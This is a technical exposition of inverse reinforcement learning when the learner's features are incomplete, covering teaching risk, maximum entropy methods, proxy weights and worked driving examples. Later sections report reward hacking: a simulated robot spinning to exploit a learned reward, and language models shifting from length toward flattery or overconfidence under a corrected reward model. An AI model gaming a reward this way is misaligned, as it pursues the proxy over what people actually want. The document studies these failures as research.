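Haug and colleagues introduce the smooth boundary as a technical assumption needed only for their proofs. In the finite decision processes they study, however, the assumption fails whenever the feature expectations vary in two or more dimensions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies by their discounted visits to each state-action pair. They prove that the possible visit counts are exactly the weighted averages of the counts of the finitely many deterministic policies. Feature expectations are weighted sums of visit counts, so the set of possible feature expectations is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

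Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the rewards under which a policy is optimal as the normal cone at that policy. This cone is a single ray where the boundary is smooth, but at a corner it contains many reward directions. If the best policy is at a corner and the learner can represent one of these rewards, the policy looks optimal to the learner whatever the value of ρ, and Proposition 1 fails.

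Consider a ramp that leads to three lanes, described by speed and smoothness:

| Lane | Speed | Smoothness | Value per step, weights 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The driver takes the left lane. A learner that observes only speed has a risk of 0.6, but it also chooses the left lane if it puts any positive weight on speed. It loses nothing by feature matching either, because only the left lane gives a speed total of 9. Theorem 1 guarantees only that the loss is at most 6.9.

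As the driver cares more about smoothness, the left lane stays optimal until smoothness has twice the weight of speed, which corresponds to ρ = 0.89. The driver then switches to the middle lane, whose speed total of 5.4 can never look best to the learner. The learner can match that total by taking the left lane on 60% of trips and the right lane on the other 40%, but it then loses at least 4.2. So as the hidden weight grows, the possible loss stays at zero until the driver changes lanes, then jumps. Karwowski and colleagues saw the same kind of jump when they trained policies on a proxy reward in a process with two states and two actions. The optimal policy moved to a different corner only when the angle between the proxy and the true reward passed a critical value.

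The smooth picture is closer to the truth for a noisy demonstrator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a demonstrator has a single optimal policy, which changes whenever the weights do, unless the change in weights amounts to potential shaping or affects only unreachable states. Suppose a driver with β = 1 chooses among the three lanes for a single step. With weights 0.8 and 0.6, the driver takes the left, middle and right lanes 48%, 39% and 13% of the time. Without the weight on smoothness, the shares would be 46%, 33% and 21%. The left lane is the most common choice in both cases, but no weight on speed alone gives the first set of shares. A noisy driver's hidden preference therefore affects the data even when it would not change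 a perfect driver's choice.

### Risk and performance in gridworlds

To measure how well the teaching risk predicts actual losses, Haug and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid divided into 100 blocks of four cells, with one feature per block and random true weights. For every number of observed inputs from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A. Each of the resulting 500 learners used the projection algorithm to match an optimal demonstrator on the inputs it observed. The researchers scored each learner's policy from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. They ran the experiment with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

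Performance varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts, but many learners with a fairly high risk also did well. Haug and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 is "overly conservative in general". Part of the reason is that the theorem assumes the two policies differ in the most harmful direction. Two policies that settle in different blocks for c discounted steps have feature expectations c√2 apart, but their values differ only by c times the difference between two weights. With 100 random weights of total length 1, the typical weight is about 0.1 and the largest is about 0.25, so two weights rarely differ by much more than 0.5. For such a pair of policies, the bound exceeds any plausible loss once the risk ρ is above roughly 0.35. A random view with half as many inputs as features has a risk of about 0.7.

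Learners with a high risk did better when γ was larger. Haug and colleagues explain that under heavy discounting an agent has to reach good states quickly, so it needs to know where they are. With little discounting, it only needs to find a good state, even a distant one.

### Choosing which feature to teach next

Demonstrations alone cannot make up for a hidden weight, so Haug and colleagues also let the demonstrator teach the learner a new feature, which adds a row to A. For a robot, this could mean installing another sensor, and for a human, pointing out something they had overlooked. Teaching w* itself as a feature would reduce the risk to zero in one step, but it would amount to stating the true reward, so the teacher has to choose from a fixed list of features.

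Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds. If the learner's true performance is still too far from the teacher's, the teacher adds the feature from the list that lowers ρ the most, and the learner trains a new policy to match the demonstrations in its enlarged view. In the corridor, the hidden weights are largest for the two end cells, so TRGREEDY would teach one of these first. Teaching cell 5 only lowers ρ from 1 to 0.77, but it cuts the learner's loss from up to 12.4 to zero, because every other policy visits cell 5 less often than the optimal one. The algorithm's choices were also sensible in a smaller grid with 25 blocks. In most of 100 runs, it first taught the feature for one of the two high-reward blocks or one of the two obstacles.

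Haug and colleagues compared TRGREEDY with two other ways to choose from a list of 70 random features, averaging over 100 random grids with γ = 0.9. TRGREEDY did much better than random choice but slightly worse than a performance-greedy teacher, which simulates the learner's training with each candidate feature and picks the one with the best result. However, teaching 50 features this way takes 2,275 simulated training runs, and the teacher has to know which algorithm the learner uses. If the real learner resolves ties differently from the simulated one, the two can match the same totals with very different true performance. TRGREEDY needs only the true weights and the kernel of A.

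Computing the risk ρ requires the true weights w*. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, pointed out that people usually turn to inverse reinforcement learning because they don't know w*, and asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice. Another reviewer noted that the method and experiments were limited to linear views. The need for w* matters less for TRGREEDY, whose teacher knows the true weights by assumption, than for using ρ to check a learner after training. The learner can't compute its own risk, and in the corridor it gets no warning because its match is perfect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, avoid the need for true weights by having a robot look for features that vary widely across demonstrations and ask for new demonstrations that address them. This recovered rewards better than random questions did, but it can only find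 gaps in features that the robot already measures.

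## What maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning converges to when no weights are correct

Policies that match the demonstrator's features can differ widely in true reward, and which one the projection algorithm returns depends on where it starts. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to Pittsburgh taxi routes, instead chooses the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the features. Because this distribution is unique, we can work out exactly what the method converges to when no weights are correct.

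### The distribution closest to the environment's dynamics

Suppose a driver has eight routes to work. The visible feature x is 1 for main roads and 0 for side roads. The hidden feature z is 1 for well-lit routes and 0 for dark ones, and the learner's map doesn't record it. The driver cares only about lighting and picks each route with probability proportional to exp(2z).

| Routes | x | z | Driver's probability, per route | Fitted model's probability, per route |
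|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 22.0% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 22.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 7.7% |

The driver takes main roads 69% of the time and earns an average true reward of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. A learner that only has to match that 69% could earn 2 by always using lit routes, or 0 by always using dark ones.

To choose among the matching distributions, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) when P generates the outcomes. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ.

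For a path τ, let φ(τ) be its discounted feature total, so that μ_E is the average of φ(τ) over the demonstrator's paths. Let q(τ) be the product of the start and transition probabilities along the path, which is the part of its probability that comes from the environment and not from the agent. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the distribution p with the smallest KL(p‖q) among those whose average of φ(τ) is μ_E. The derivation attaches a multiplier to each constraint (w for the feature averages, λ for the probabilities adding up to 1) and sets the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero:

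log p(τ) − log q(τ) + 1 − w·φ(τ) − λ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives

p_w(τ) = q(τ) · exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the factor q, this is the noisy-choice model for whole paths, with the multipliers w as the reward weights. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the demonstrator has a linear reward, or any reward at all.

If actions have deterministic outcomes, q has the same value for every possible path. KL(p‖q) is then minus the entropy of p, up to a constant, so the distribution closest to the dynamics is also the one with the highest entropy. Ziebart and colleagues derived the model this way for deterministic environments and used an approximation for stochastic ones.

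In the eight-route example, the model is p_w ∝ exp(wx), so routes of the same type, main or side, have the same probability. The main roads' combined share is 69% when w = ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.80.

### The member of the family closest to the data

The same distribution also comes out of maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths is

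w·μ_E − log Z(w) + a term that does not depend on w.

Ziebart and colleagues showed that the gradient of the average log-likelihood is μ_E, the demonstrator's average features, minus the model's average of φ(τ). The two averages are therefore equal at the maximum. The Hessian is minus the covariance of the features under the model, so every local maximum is global.

With unlimited data, maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to minimizing KL(P‖p_w), where P is the demonstrator's distribution. The divergence equals the average of log P minus the average of log p_w, both taken under P, and only the second average depends on w.

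The model therefore solves two minimization problems. The first minimizes KL(p‖q) over its first argument, p, which ranges over all distributions that match the features. The second minimizes KL(P‖p_w) over its second argument, p_w, which ranges over the exponential family. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) call the first an information projection and the second a moment projection.

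*On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) uses "information projection" for finding the family member closest to the data, which Osa and colleagues call a moment projection. The order of the arguments in the divergence shows which problem an author means. Osa and colleagues also warn that the two projections give different answers, because a moment projection averages over several peaks in the data while an information projection concentrates on one. That warning applies to projecting the same distribution onto the same family in both directions. Here the information projection starts from the dynamics and the moment projection starts from the data, and both give the same distribution.

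### The part of the misfit that data cannot remove

Let w* be the best-fit weights. For any other weights w,

KL(P‖p_w) = KL(P‖p_w*) + KL(p_w*‖p_w).

This is known as the Pythagorean identity, because divergences add up here as squared distances do in a right triangle. To prove it, subtract the first term on the right from the left-hand side, which leaves

E_P[ log p_w* − log p_w ] = E_P[ (w* − w)·φ(τ) ] + log Z(w) − log Z(w*).

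The dynamics q cancel, so the path appears only through φ(τ). Since P and p_w* have the same average of φ(τ), replacing P with p_w* doesn't change the expectation. The expectation of log p_w* − log p_w under p_w* is KL(p_w*‖p_w), which completes the proof.

The proof doesn't require P to belong to the family, so under misspecification the learner still converges to weights that match the feature averages exactly. No choice of weights reduces the remaining divergence, KL(P‖p_w*).

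For the eight routes, the remaining divergence is 0.25 nats. With a weight of 2, which would be correct if x and z were the same feature, the divergence is 0.38 nats. By the identity, 0.25 of this is unavoidable and the other 0.13 comes from using the wrong member of the family.

Finite matching weights may not exist. If the driver never took a side road, for example, the likelihood would keep rising as the weight on x grew. Bec and colleagues note that on a finite set of outcomes, matching weights always exist if every outcome has some probability. They also prove that, among a broad class of smooth divergence measures (f-divergences), only the Kullback-Leibler divergence always makes the best approximation match the demonstrator's feature averages. When the model is wrong, a learner that minimized another common measure, such as the Hellinger distance, would generally end up with different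 averages.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound how quickly the learner approaches w* when rewards are linear, without assuming that any weights are correct. They call a problem misspecified when no reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator's distribution over paths. This includes cases where the demonstrator's reward is in the class but its noise differs from what the model assumes. With high probability, the divergence after n demonstrations is at most the fixed term KL(P‖p_w*) plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

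In the eight-route example, the classical large-sample formulas give an average excess of 1/(2n) nats after n trips. At 100 trips the excess is about 0.005, while the fixed term is still 0.25. The fitted weight's standard error falls from about 0.22 after 100 trips to 0.02 after 10,000. More data makes the learner more certain about 0.80 but brings it no closer to the driver's actual preference.

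With eight routes and plenty of trips, the learner could detect the remaining divergence, because the fitted model gives the four side roads equal shares while the driver takes one particular side road on 71% of side-road trips. A city has far too many routes for this kind of check. The learner can always measure its log loss, the average of −log p_w over the demonstrations. This equals the driver's own entropy plus the divergence, but the learner can't separate the two from the total alone. In the example, the log loss is 2.01 nats, of which 1.75 are entropy and 0.25 are divergence (with rounding).

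Comparing two models is easier because the drivers' entropy cancels. For taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues reported an average log probability of −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under a model that scores single actions. The maximum entropy model is therefore about 1.06 closer to the drivers' behavior, but these numbers don't show how far it still is from that behavior.

### The best predictor and the best policy

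A learner that follows the fitted model takes lit routes 60% of the time, so its true reward is 1.19. That is 0.57 less than the driver's 1.76, even though the learner matches the driver perfectly on x.

The remaining divergence limits how large this gap can be. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If rewards lie within a range of width r, the difference in average reward is at most r times this distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(KL/2). For the eight routes, √(0.253/2) = 0.356 and r = 2, so the gap can be at most 0.71. The actual distance is 0.286, which gives a gap of 0.57. The bound is looser than the actual gap only because of Pinsker's inequality, since all the probability that the model misplaces moves from lit routes to dark ones.

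The bound based on representation error is weaker here. Even if we add a constant, which doesn't affect a one-time choice, the best weighted sum is still off by 1 on some route, so the bound allows a loss of 2. It must hold for every policy that matches the features, including the one that only uses dark routes. Pinsker's inequality applies to one particular policy and uses the demonstrator's whole distribution.

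Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour draw a related distinction between test rewards inside and outside the learner's class. If the reward is inside the class, the feature-matching guarantee applies, so in the example any reward that depends only on x has a gap of zero. If it is outside, the guarantee has to rely on a distance between path distributions, which doesn't shrink to zero under misspecification.

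The weight that best predicts the driver differs from the one that earns the most under the driver's reward function. A learner with weight w takes main roads with probability e^w/(1 + e^w). Three quarters of the main roads are lit, compared with one quarter of the side roads, so the learner's expected reward under the driver's reward function is 0.5 plus that probability.

| Weight on x | Divergence from the driver, KL(P‖p_w) | True reward |
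|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 (best fit) | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| No limit (main roads only) | Infinite | 1.50 |

Every weight on x above 0.80 predicts the driver's choices worse than 0.80 does but yields a higher true reward. Log loss, unlike the true reward, heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something the driver often does, and the driver takes the lit side road on 22% of trips. A large weight on x makes that route very unlikely under the model, so maximum likelihood selects a smaller weight.

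Minimizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_w‖P), gives a weight of exactly 1. This is equivalent to maximizing the true reward plus the entropy of the learner's choices, so the objective rewards the learner for doing well by the driver's standards and for varying its choices. But computing it requires the driver's probability for every route the learner might take, which demonstrations in a large environment don't provide.

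Planning with the fitted weights, instead of sampling routes from the model, also avoids the loss from imitating the driver's noise. With any positive weight on x, the planner chooses only main roads and gets a reward of 1.50. This works because main roads are usually lit in this town, and the same weight could lead to poor routes in a town where they are not.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

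The path model has a separate problem when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a driver can take a safe road with reward 0 or a bridge that is open half the time, with reward 3 if it is open and −5 if it is closed. The bridge is worth −1 on average. The path model gives the safe road a score of exp(0) = 1 and the bridge a score of 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻⁵ ≈ 10.05, so it predicts that the driver takes the bridge 91% of the time. It also predicts that the bridge is open on more than 99.9% of the trips that use it.

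Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fault by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. The model then treats an agent as able to obtain any outcome in exchange for a reward penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. For an open bridge, the penalty is only ln 2 = 0.69, which leaves 2.31 of the reward of 3. The derivation from the dynamics has the same weakness because it keeps the distribution close to q but lets the transition probabilities shift, although no driver can change how often the bridge is open. A learner that uses this model will fit wrong weights even if it has every relevant feature.

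Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced path entropy with causal entropy. This is the expected discounted sum, over time steps, of the entropy of the agent's choice given what it knows at that point. The entropy of a whole path equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, and only the causal part is up to the agent. Maximizing it subject to feature matching leads to a backward recursion, here with features of states and actions:

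Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

This is ordinary planning with a soft maximum (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) in place of the maximum over actions. At the bridge, the expectation is taken outside the exponential, so the bridge scores −1 and the model gives it a probability of 27%. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the recursion reproduces the path model. In the earlier case of three equally good routes, the first choice that two of them share is worth ln 2 more than the alternative, so each route again has probability 1/3.

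The conclusions about misspecification also hold when transitions are random. Without discounting, the log probability of the actions along a path is w·φ(τ) − V(s₀) plus one term per transition, equal to the expected value of the next state minus its actual value. These terms average to zero, so the demonstrator's average log loss is E[V(s₀)] − w·μ_E, which depends on the demonstrator only through its feature expectations. The earlier proof of the Pythagorean identity therefore still works.

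With finite data, however, the observed frequencies of random outcomes don't exactly match their probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that maximum likelihood and the feature-matching version of the method agree with unlimited data, and also with finite data if the environment is deterministic. In stochastic environments, their objectives differ on finite data. Feature matching is still a convex problem, so every local minimum is global, but maximum likelihood is in general not convex.

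Researchers have since applied the causal version beyond single agents. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses it with linear rewards to model very large populations whose members react to one another.

### A guarantee about worst-case prediction

In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) justify choosing the distribution with the highest entropy without assuming that the model is true, an idea they trace to Topsøe's work in 1979. In their game, a forecaster announces a probability for every outcome. An opponent then picks the true distribution P from all those with the required averages, and the forecaster's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs.

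When all possible paths have the same q, the maximum entropy forecast p_w* pays

E_P[ −log p_w*(τ) ] = log Z(w*) − w*·μ_E

up to a constant. P enters only through its feature averages, so the forecaster pays the same whichever P the opponent picks. One possible pick is p_w* itself, so this common amount is the entropy of p_w*. Any other forecast would pay more than that if the opponent picked p_w*, because the best forecast for a distribution is the distribution itself. So no forecast has a smaller worst-case loss.

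For the eight routes, the maximum entropy forecast has an expected log loss of 2.01 nats for every driver who takes main roads 69% of the time. A forecast that assumes the driver cares about lighting, using exp(2z), has a loss of only 1.75 nats for the real driver, but 2.32 for a driver who ignores lighting and 3.51 for one who uses only dark routes.

Ziebart claims the same guarantee for causal entropy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) present the principle for any unknown process that interacts with a known one in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*. Chen and Ziebart prove the guarantee for the reverse task, estimating unknown dynamics under a known policy, in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The same argument works for reward learning because the loss E[V(s₀)] − w·μ_E again depends on the demonstrator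 only through its feature expectations.

The guarantee holds under misspecification because it covers only predictions in the environment where the demonstrations took place, not the demonstrator's reward. The weights may not describe what the demonstrator wants, and a policy based on them may earn little reward. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticize maximum entropy, and they point out that minimax reasoning has problems of its own and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

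A good fit isn't evidence that the reward is correct. Any policy π that gives every action some probability can be fit exactly by setting the reward of an action to log π(a | s), because V is then zero everywhere and the recursion returns π. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward that the model assigns to such a policy is still well defined when the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes, but it need not be the demonstrator's own.

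### Bayesian learners grow confident in the wrong weights

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over rewards and update it with each demonstration. In Ramachandran and Amir's (2007) version, as Osa and colleagues describe it, the posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times an exponential score for how good the demonstrated actions are under that reward. Gleave and Toyer note that this keeps every reward compatible with the demonstrations as a candidate, provided the prior includes it, which protects against ambiguity. Under misspecification, the posterior still narrows even though no reward in the prior is correct.

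Each demonstration τ changes the log odds of w* against another weight vector w by log p_w*(τ) − log p_w(τ). The average change is KL(P‖p_w) − KL(P‖p_w*), which equals KL(p_w*‖p_w) by the Pythagorean identity and is positive for any w that predicts different behavior. The evidence against every such w therefore grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the posterior concentrates around w*, provided the prior does not rule it out.

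In the eight-route example, the log-likelihood is on average 0.127 nats per trip higher with a weight of 0.80 than with a weight of 2. After 100 trips, the odds in favor of 0.80 over 2 have typically grown by a factor of about 340,000. With a flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.22 after 100 trips and about 0.02 after 10,000. By then the learner is almost certain that the driver mildly prefers main roads, although the driver has no preference about road type.

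In this example the posterior's width equals the sampling error of the fitted weight, because a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 has the same variance under any two distributions with the same average. In general the two differ, because the posterior's width depends on how much the features vary under the model, while the sampling error also depends on how much they vary across the demonstrator's actual paths. If a single feature's actual variance is twice its variance under the model, the posterior is too narrow by a factor of √2, even as a measure of uncertainty about w*.

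If the prior also covers weights on z, the true model gains 0.25 nats per trip on the best model without z, and after 100 trips the odds in its favor have typically grown by a factor of about 100 billion. A Bayesian learner can use this strong evidence about lighting only if its prior includes rewards that depend on lighting.

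## How visible features take on weight for a missing one

The learner in the eight-route town gave main roads a weight of 0.80, although the driver cares only about lighting. Three of the four main roads are lit, but only one of the four side roads is, so a driver who looks for lit routes mostly ends up on main roads. The learner's map doesn't show lighting, so the learner can fit this behavior only by giving main roads a positive weight. The 0.80 is a proxy weight, a weight that a visible feature receives because it is correlated with a missing one. Statisticians call this effect in regression omitted-variable bias.

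### Omitted variables in regression

*Long Story Short* (2021) defines the bias in linear models as the difference between two regressions: a long one that includes every relevant variable and a short one that leaves some out. Suppose the long regression is Y = a + bX + cZ. The short regression omits Z, and its coefficient on X comes out as

b + c·d,

where d is the slope we get by regressing Z on X. To see why, write Z as a constant plus dX plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with X. Substituting this into the long regression gives X a total coefficient of b + cd, and the remainder becomes noise. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the same formula for the bias, c·d, whose sign depends only on the signs of the missing coefficient and the slope.

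If the learner could observe the true reward of each route, this formula would apply directly. The driver's reward is 2z, so main roads average 1.5 and side roads 0.5, and a regression of reward on x has a slope of 1.0. In the formula, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

### From rewards to choices

The learner observes choices instead of rewards, but a similar formula holds when the weights are small. Suppose the driver chooses route τ with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(τ) + v·z(τ)), where z is the missing feature and v its weight. The learner fits a model in which this probability is proportional to exp(ŵ·φ(τ)). Maximum likelihood makes the average of φ under the model equal its average under the driver's choices, so to find ŵ we need to know how these averages depend on the weights.

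Call the set of available options the menu, and let E₀ and Cov₀ be the average and covariance over the menu, with every option counted equally. For a small reward r, exp(r) is about 1 + r. The average of φ when options have probabilities proportional to exp(r) is then approximately

E₀[φ(1 + r)] / E₀[1 + r] ≈ E₀[φ] + Cov₀(φ, r).

Let C be the covariance matrix of the visible features over the menu, and c the vector of their covariances with z. The driver's average features are about E₀[φ] + Cw + cv, and the model's are about E₀[φ] + Cŵ. Setting the two equal gives

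ŵ ≈ w + C⁻¹cv.

This is the regression formula again, with C⁻¹c as the slope. For the eight routes, x has variance 1/4 and covariance 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8 with z, so the predicted weight is 0 + 4 × 1/8 × 2 = 1.0. The fitted weight is 0.80.

The formula overshoots because a weight of 2 isn't small. In this town we can also solve for the fitted weight exactly. The driver's odds of taking a main road are eʷ(3eᵛ + 1)/(eᵛ + 3), and the model's are e^ŵ, so

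ŵ = w + ln( (3eᵛ + 1)/(eᵛ + 3) ).

| True weight on lighting, v | Proxy weight by the formula | Proxy weight in the exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

The exact proxy weight cannot exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because even a driver who takes only lit routes uses the lit side road one time in four. Similar approximations for logistic regression also hold only for small parameter values, as *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) notes.

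The covariances have to come from the menu of available routes, not from the trips the driver took, because the fitted weight depends on how the chosen routes differ from the available ones. Lighting hardly varies across the actual trips, since 88% of them use lit routes, and covariances from those trips would predict a proxy weight of 0.49. For a driver who takes only lit routes, lighting doesn't vary at all in the data, so its covariance with road type is zero, yet the fitted weight on main roads is 1.10.

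### A fitted weight with the wrong sign

Now suppose the driver mildly dislikes main roads, with a true weight of −0.5 on x and still 2 on lighting. The driver takes the only lit side road on 30% of trips and each of the three lit main roads on 18%. Because more main roads are lit, the driver still takes main roads on 57% of trips. The fitted weight is −0.5 + 0.80 = +0.30, so the learner infers that the driver likes main roads.

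The same happens with any dislike weaker than 0.80. After 10,000 trips the estimate is about 15 standard errors above zero, so the learner is almost certain of the wrong sign.

### When the menu or the optimizer changes

Suppose roadworks close six of the eight routes, leaving only a dark main road and a lit side road. The first driver, who has no preference between road types, takes the side road 88% of the time. A learner that maximizes its fitted reward of 0.80x always takes the dark main road, earning 0 instead of 2 on every trip. Choosing at random would lose only 1 on average. For the driver who dislikes main roads, the learner loses 2.5 per trip.

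If we fit the learner again on this new menu, the weight on x becomes −2. The driver's preferences are the same, but road type and lighting are now perfectly negatively correlated. A proxy weight therefore depends on both the driver's preferences and the menu, and the learner cannot separate their effects.

The error is easy to miss in the original town, because the model predicts the right share of main roads and planning with the fitted weight still earns 1.50 per trip.

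Changing how the planner optimizes can expose the error even if the available roads stay the same. The fitted reward is equal for all four main roads, and the planner earns an average of 1.50 only if it picks among them at random. If it breaks ties by distance and the dark main road is the shortest, it takes that road every time and earns 0.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of the paper's simulations, autonomous cars help regulate traffic, and average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Optimizing speed breaks the correlation. Laidlaw et al. prove a lower bound on the improvement in true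 reward when the learner optimizes the proxy with a penalty for visiting states and actions at different rates from the base policy. The penalty protects against a stronger optimizer in the same environment, but not against changes to the environment, such as roadworks.

Other methods limit how the weights generalize to new states. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the weights a designer chose as evidence about the true reward only in the training environment, and has the robot avoid states where the remaining candidate rewards disagree. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) matches each new state to a training state that is equivalent given the user's intent, which a language model infers from the demonstrations. Neither approach would help the driver's learner unless its data included lighting in some form.

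### Proxy features in learned rewards

Most experiments on this problem use comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better. Each comparison is a choice from a menu of two, so the same reasoning applies. In an early systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks. They added noise to an expert policy to get trajectories of varying quality, and labeled 52,326 pairs for each task using a known true reward. They then fitted a neural network to the labels and trained a policy on the learned reward.

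| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the failure came from the reward, not from policy training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High angular velocity was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot spun far faster than anything in that data.

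Those experiments show how a learner can pick the wrong explanation when a right one is available, because the learner had every relevant feature. Another experiment by Tien and colleagues is closer to the eight routes. When they hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put more weight on one relevant feature, a component of the distance between spoon and mouth, and on three irrelevant ones, a joint angle and two components of the action.

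A policy that also could not see the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. So the policy didn't need to see the food to feed someone, and the missing feature hurt performance only through the inferred reward. This result comes from one simulated task with labels generated by a program, and the reward model was a neural network, so the formula for ŵ doesn't predict the size of the effect.

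### Suppressing one proxy

If a designer deletes a visible feature because its weight stands in for a missing one, any other visible features that correlate with the missing feature take over part of that weight.

Suppose a larger town has 32 routes, half of them lit, and the learner sees two features: whether a route is a main road and whether it passes shops. Three quarters of lit routes are main roads, compared with one quarter of dark routes, and the same proportions pass shops. The two features are unrelated among lit routes and among dark routes. For the driver who cares only about lighting, the fit gives each feature a weight of 0.65. Refitting without the shops feature raises the weight on main roads to 0.80.

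Something similar can happen without refitting the reward. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, reward models for language models can score well by exploiting length, an agreeable tone or flattery, which correlate with human preferences in the training data. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the length bias by subtracting a length penalty from an existing reward model's score while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

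With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't affect confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization moving from length to confidence, which the reward model also rewards. The penalty may also have increased confidence more directly, because a short answer has less room for hedging or working through a question. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one the penalty made answers worse in a way that checking length would have missed.

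They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if it uses the true reward. In their construction, the reward model, correction and test data stay fixed, but the correction succeeds, shifts the bias or overshoots depending on which language model training starts from. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring the other features on responses from the newly trained model. None of the 30 published mitigation works they surveyed reported enough of these measurements to certify success.

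### Do varied demonstrations break the correlation?

Collecting more varied demonstrations can stop the visible feature from standing in for the missing one, but only if the demonstrators choose from different sets of options. Adding more drivers from the same town leaves the options unchanged, so the covariances between the visible and missing features stay the same.

Suppose the driver also makes trips in a second town, where the pattern is reversed, with one of four main roads lit and three of four side roads lit. The driver earns 1.76 per trip in either town.

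| Demonstrations from | Fitted weight on main roads | Planner's reward in town 1 | Planner's reward in town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Town 2 | −0.80 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Both equally | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooling the data breaks the correlation between main roads and lighting, so the learner correctly infers that the driver doesn't care about road type. But road type is its only feature, so it can't learn the driver's preference for lighting. It is now indifferent between all routes and earns no more reward than choosing at random. In town 1, it does worse than the learner with the biased weight.

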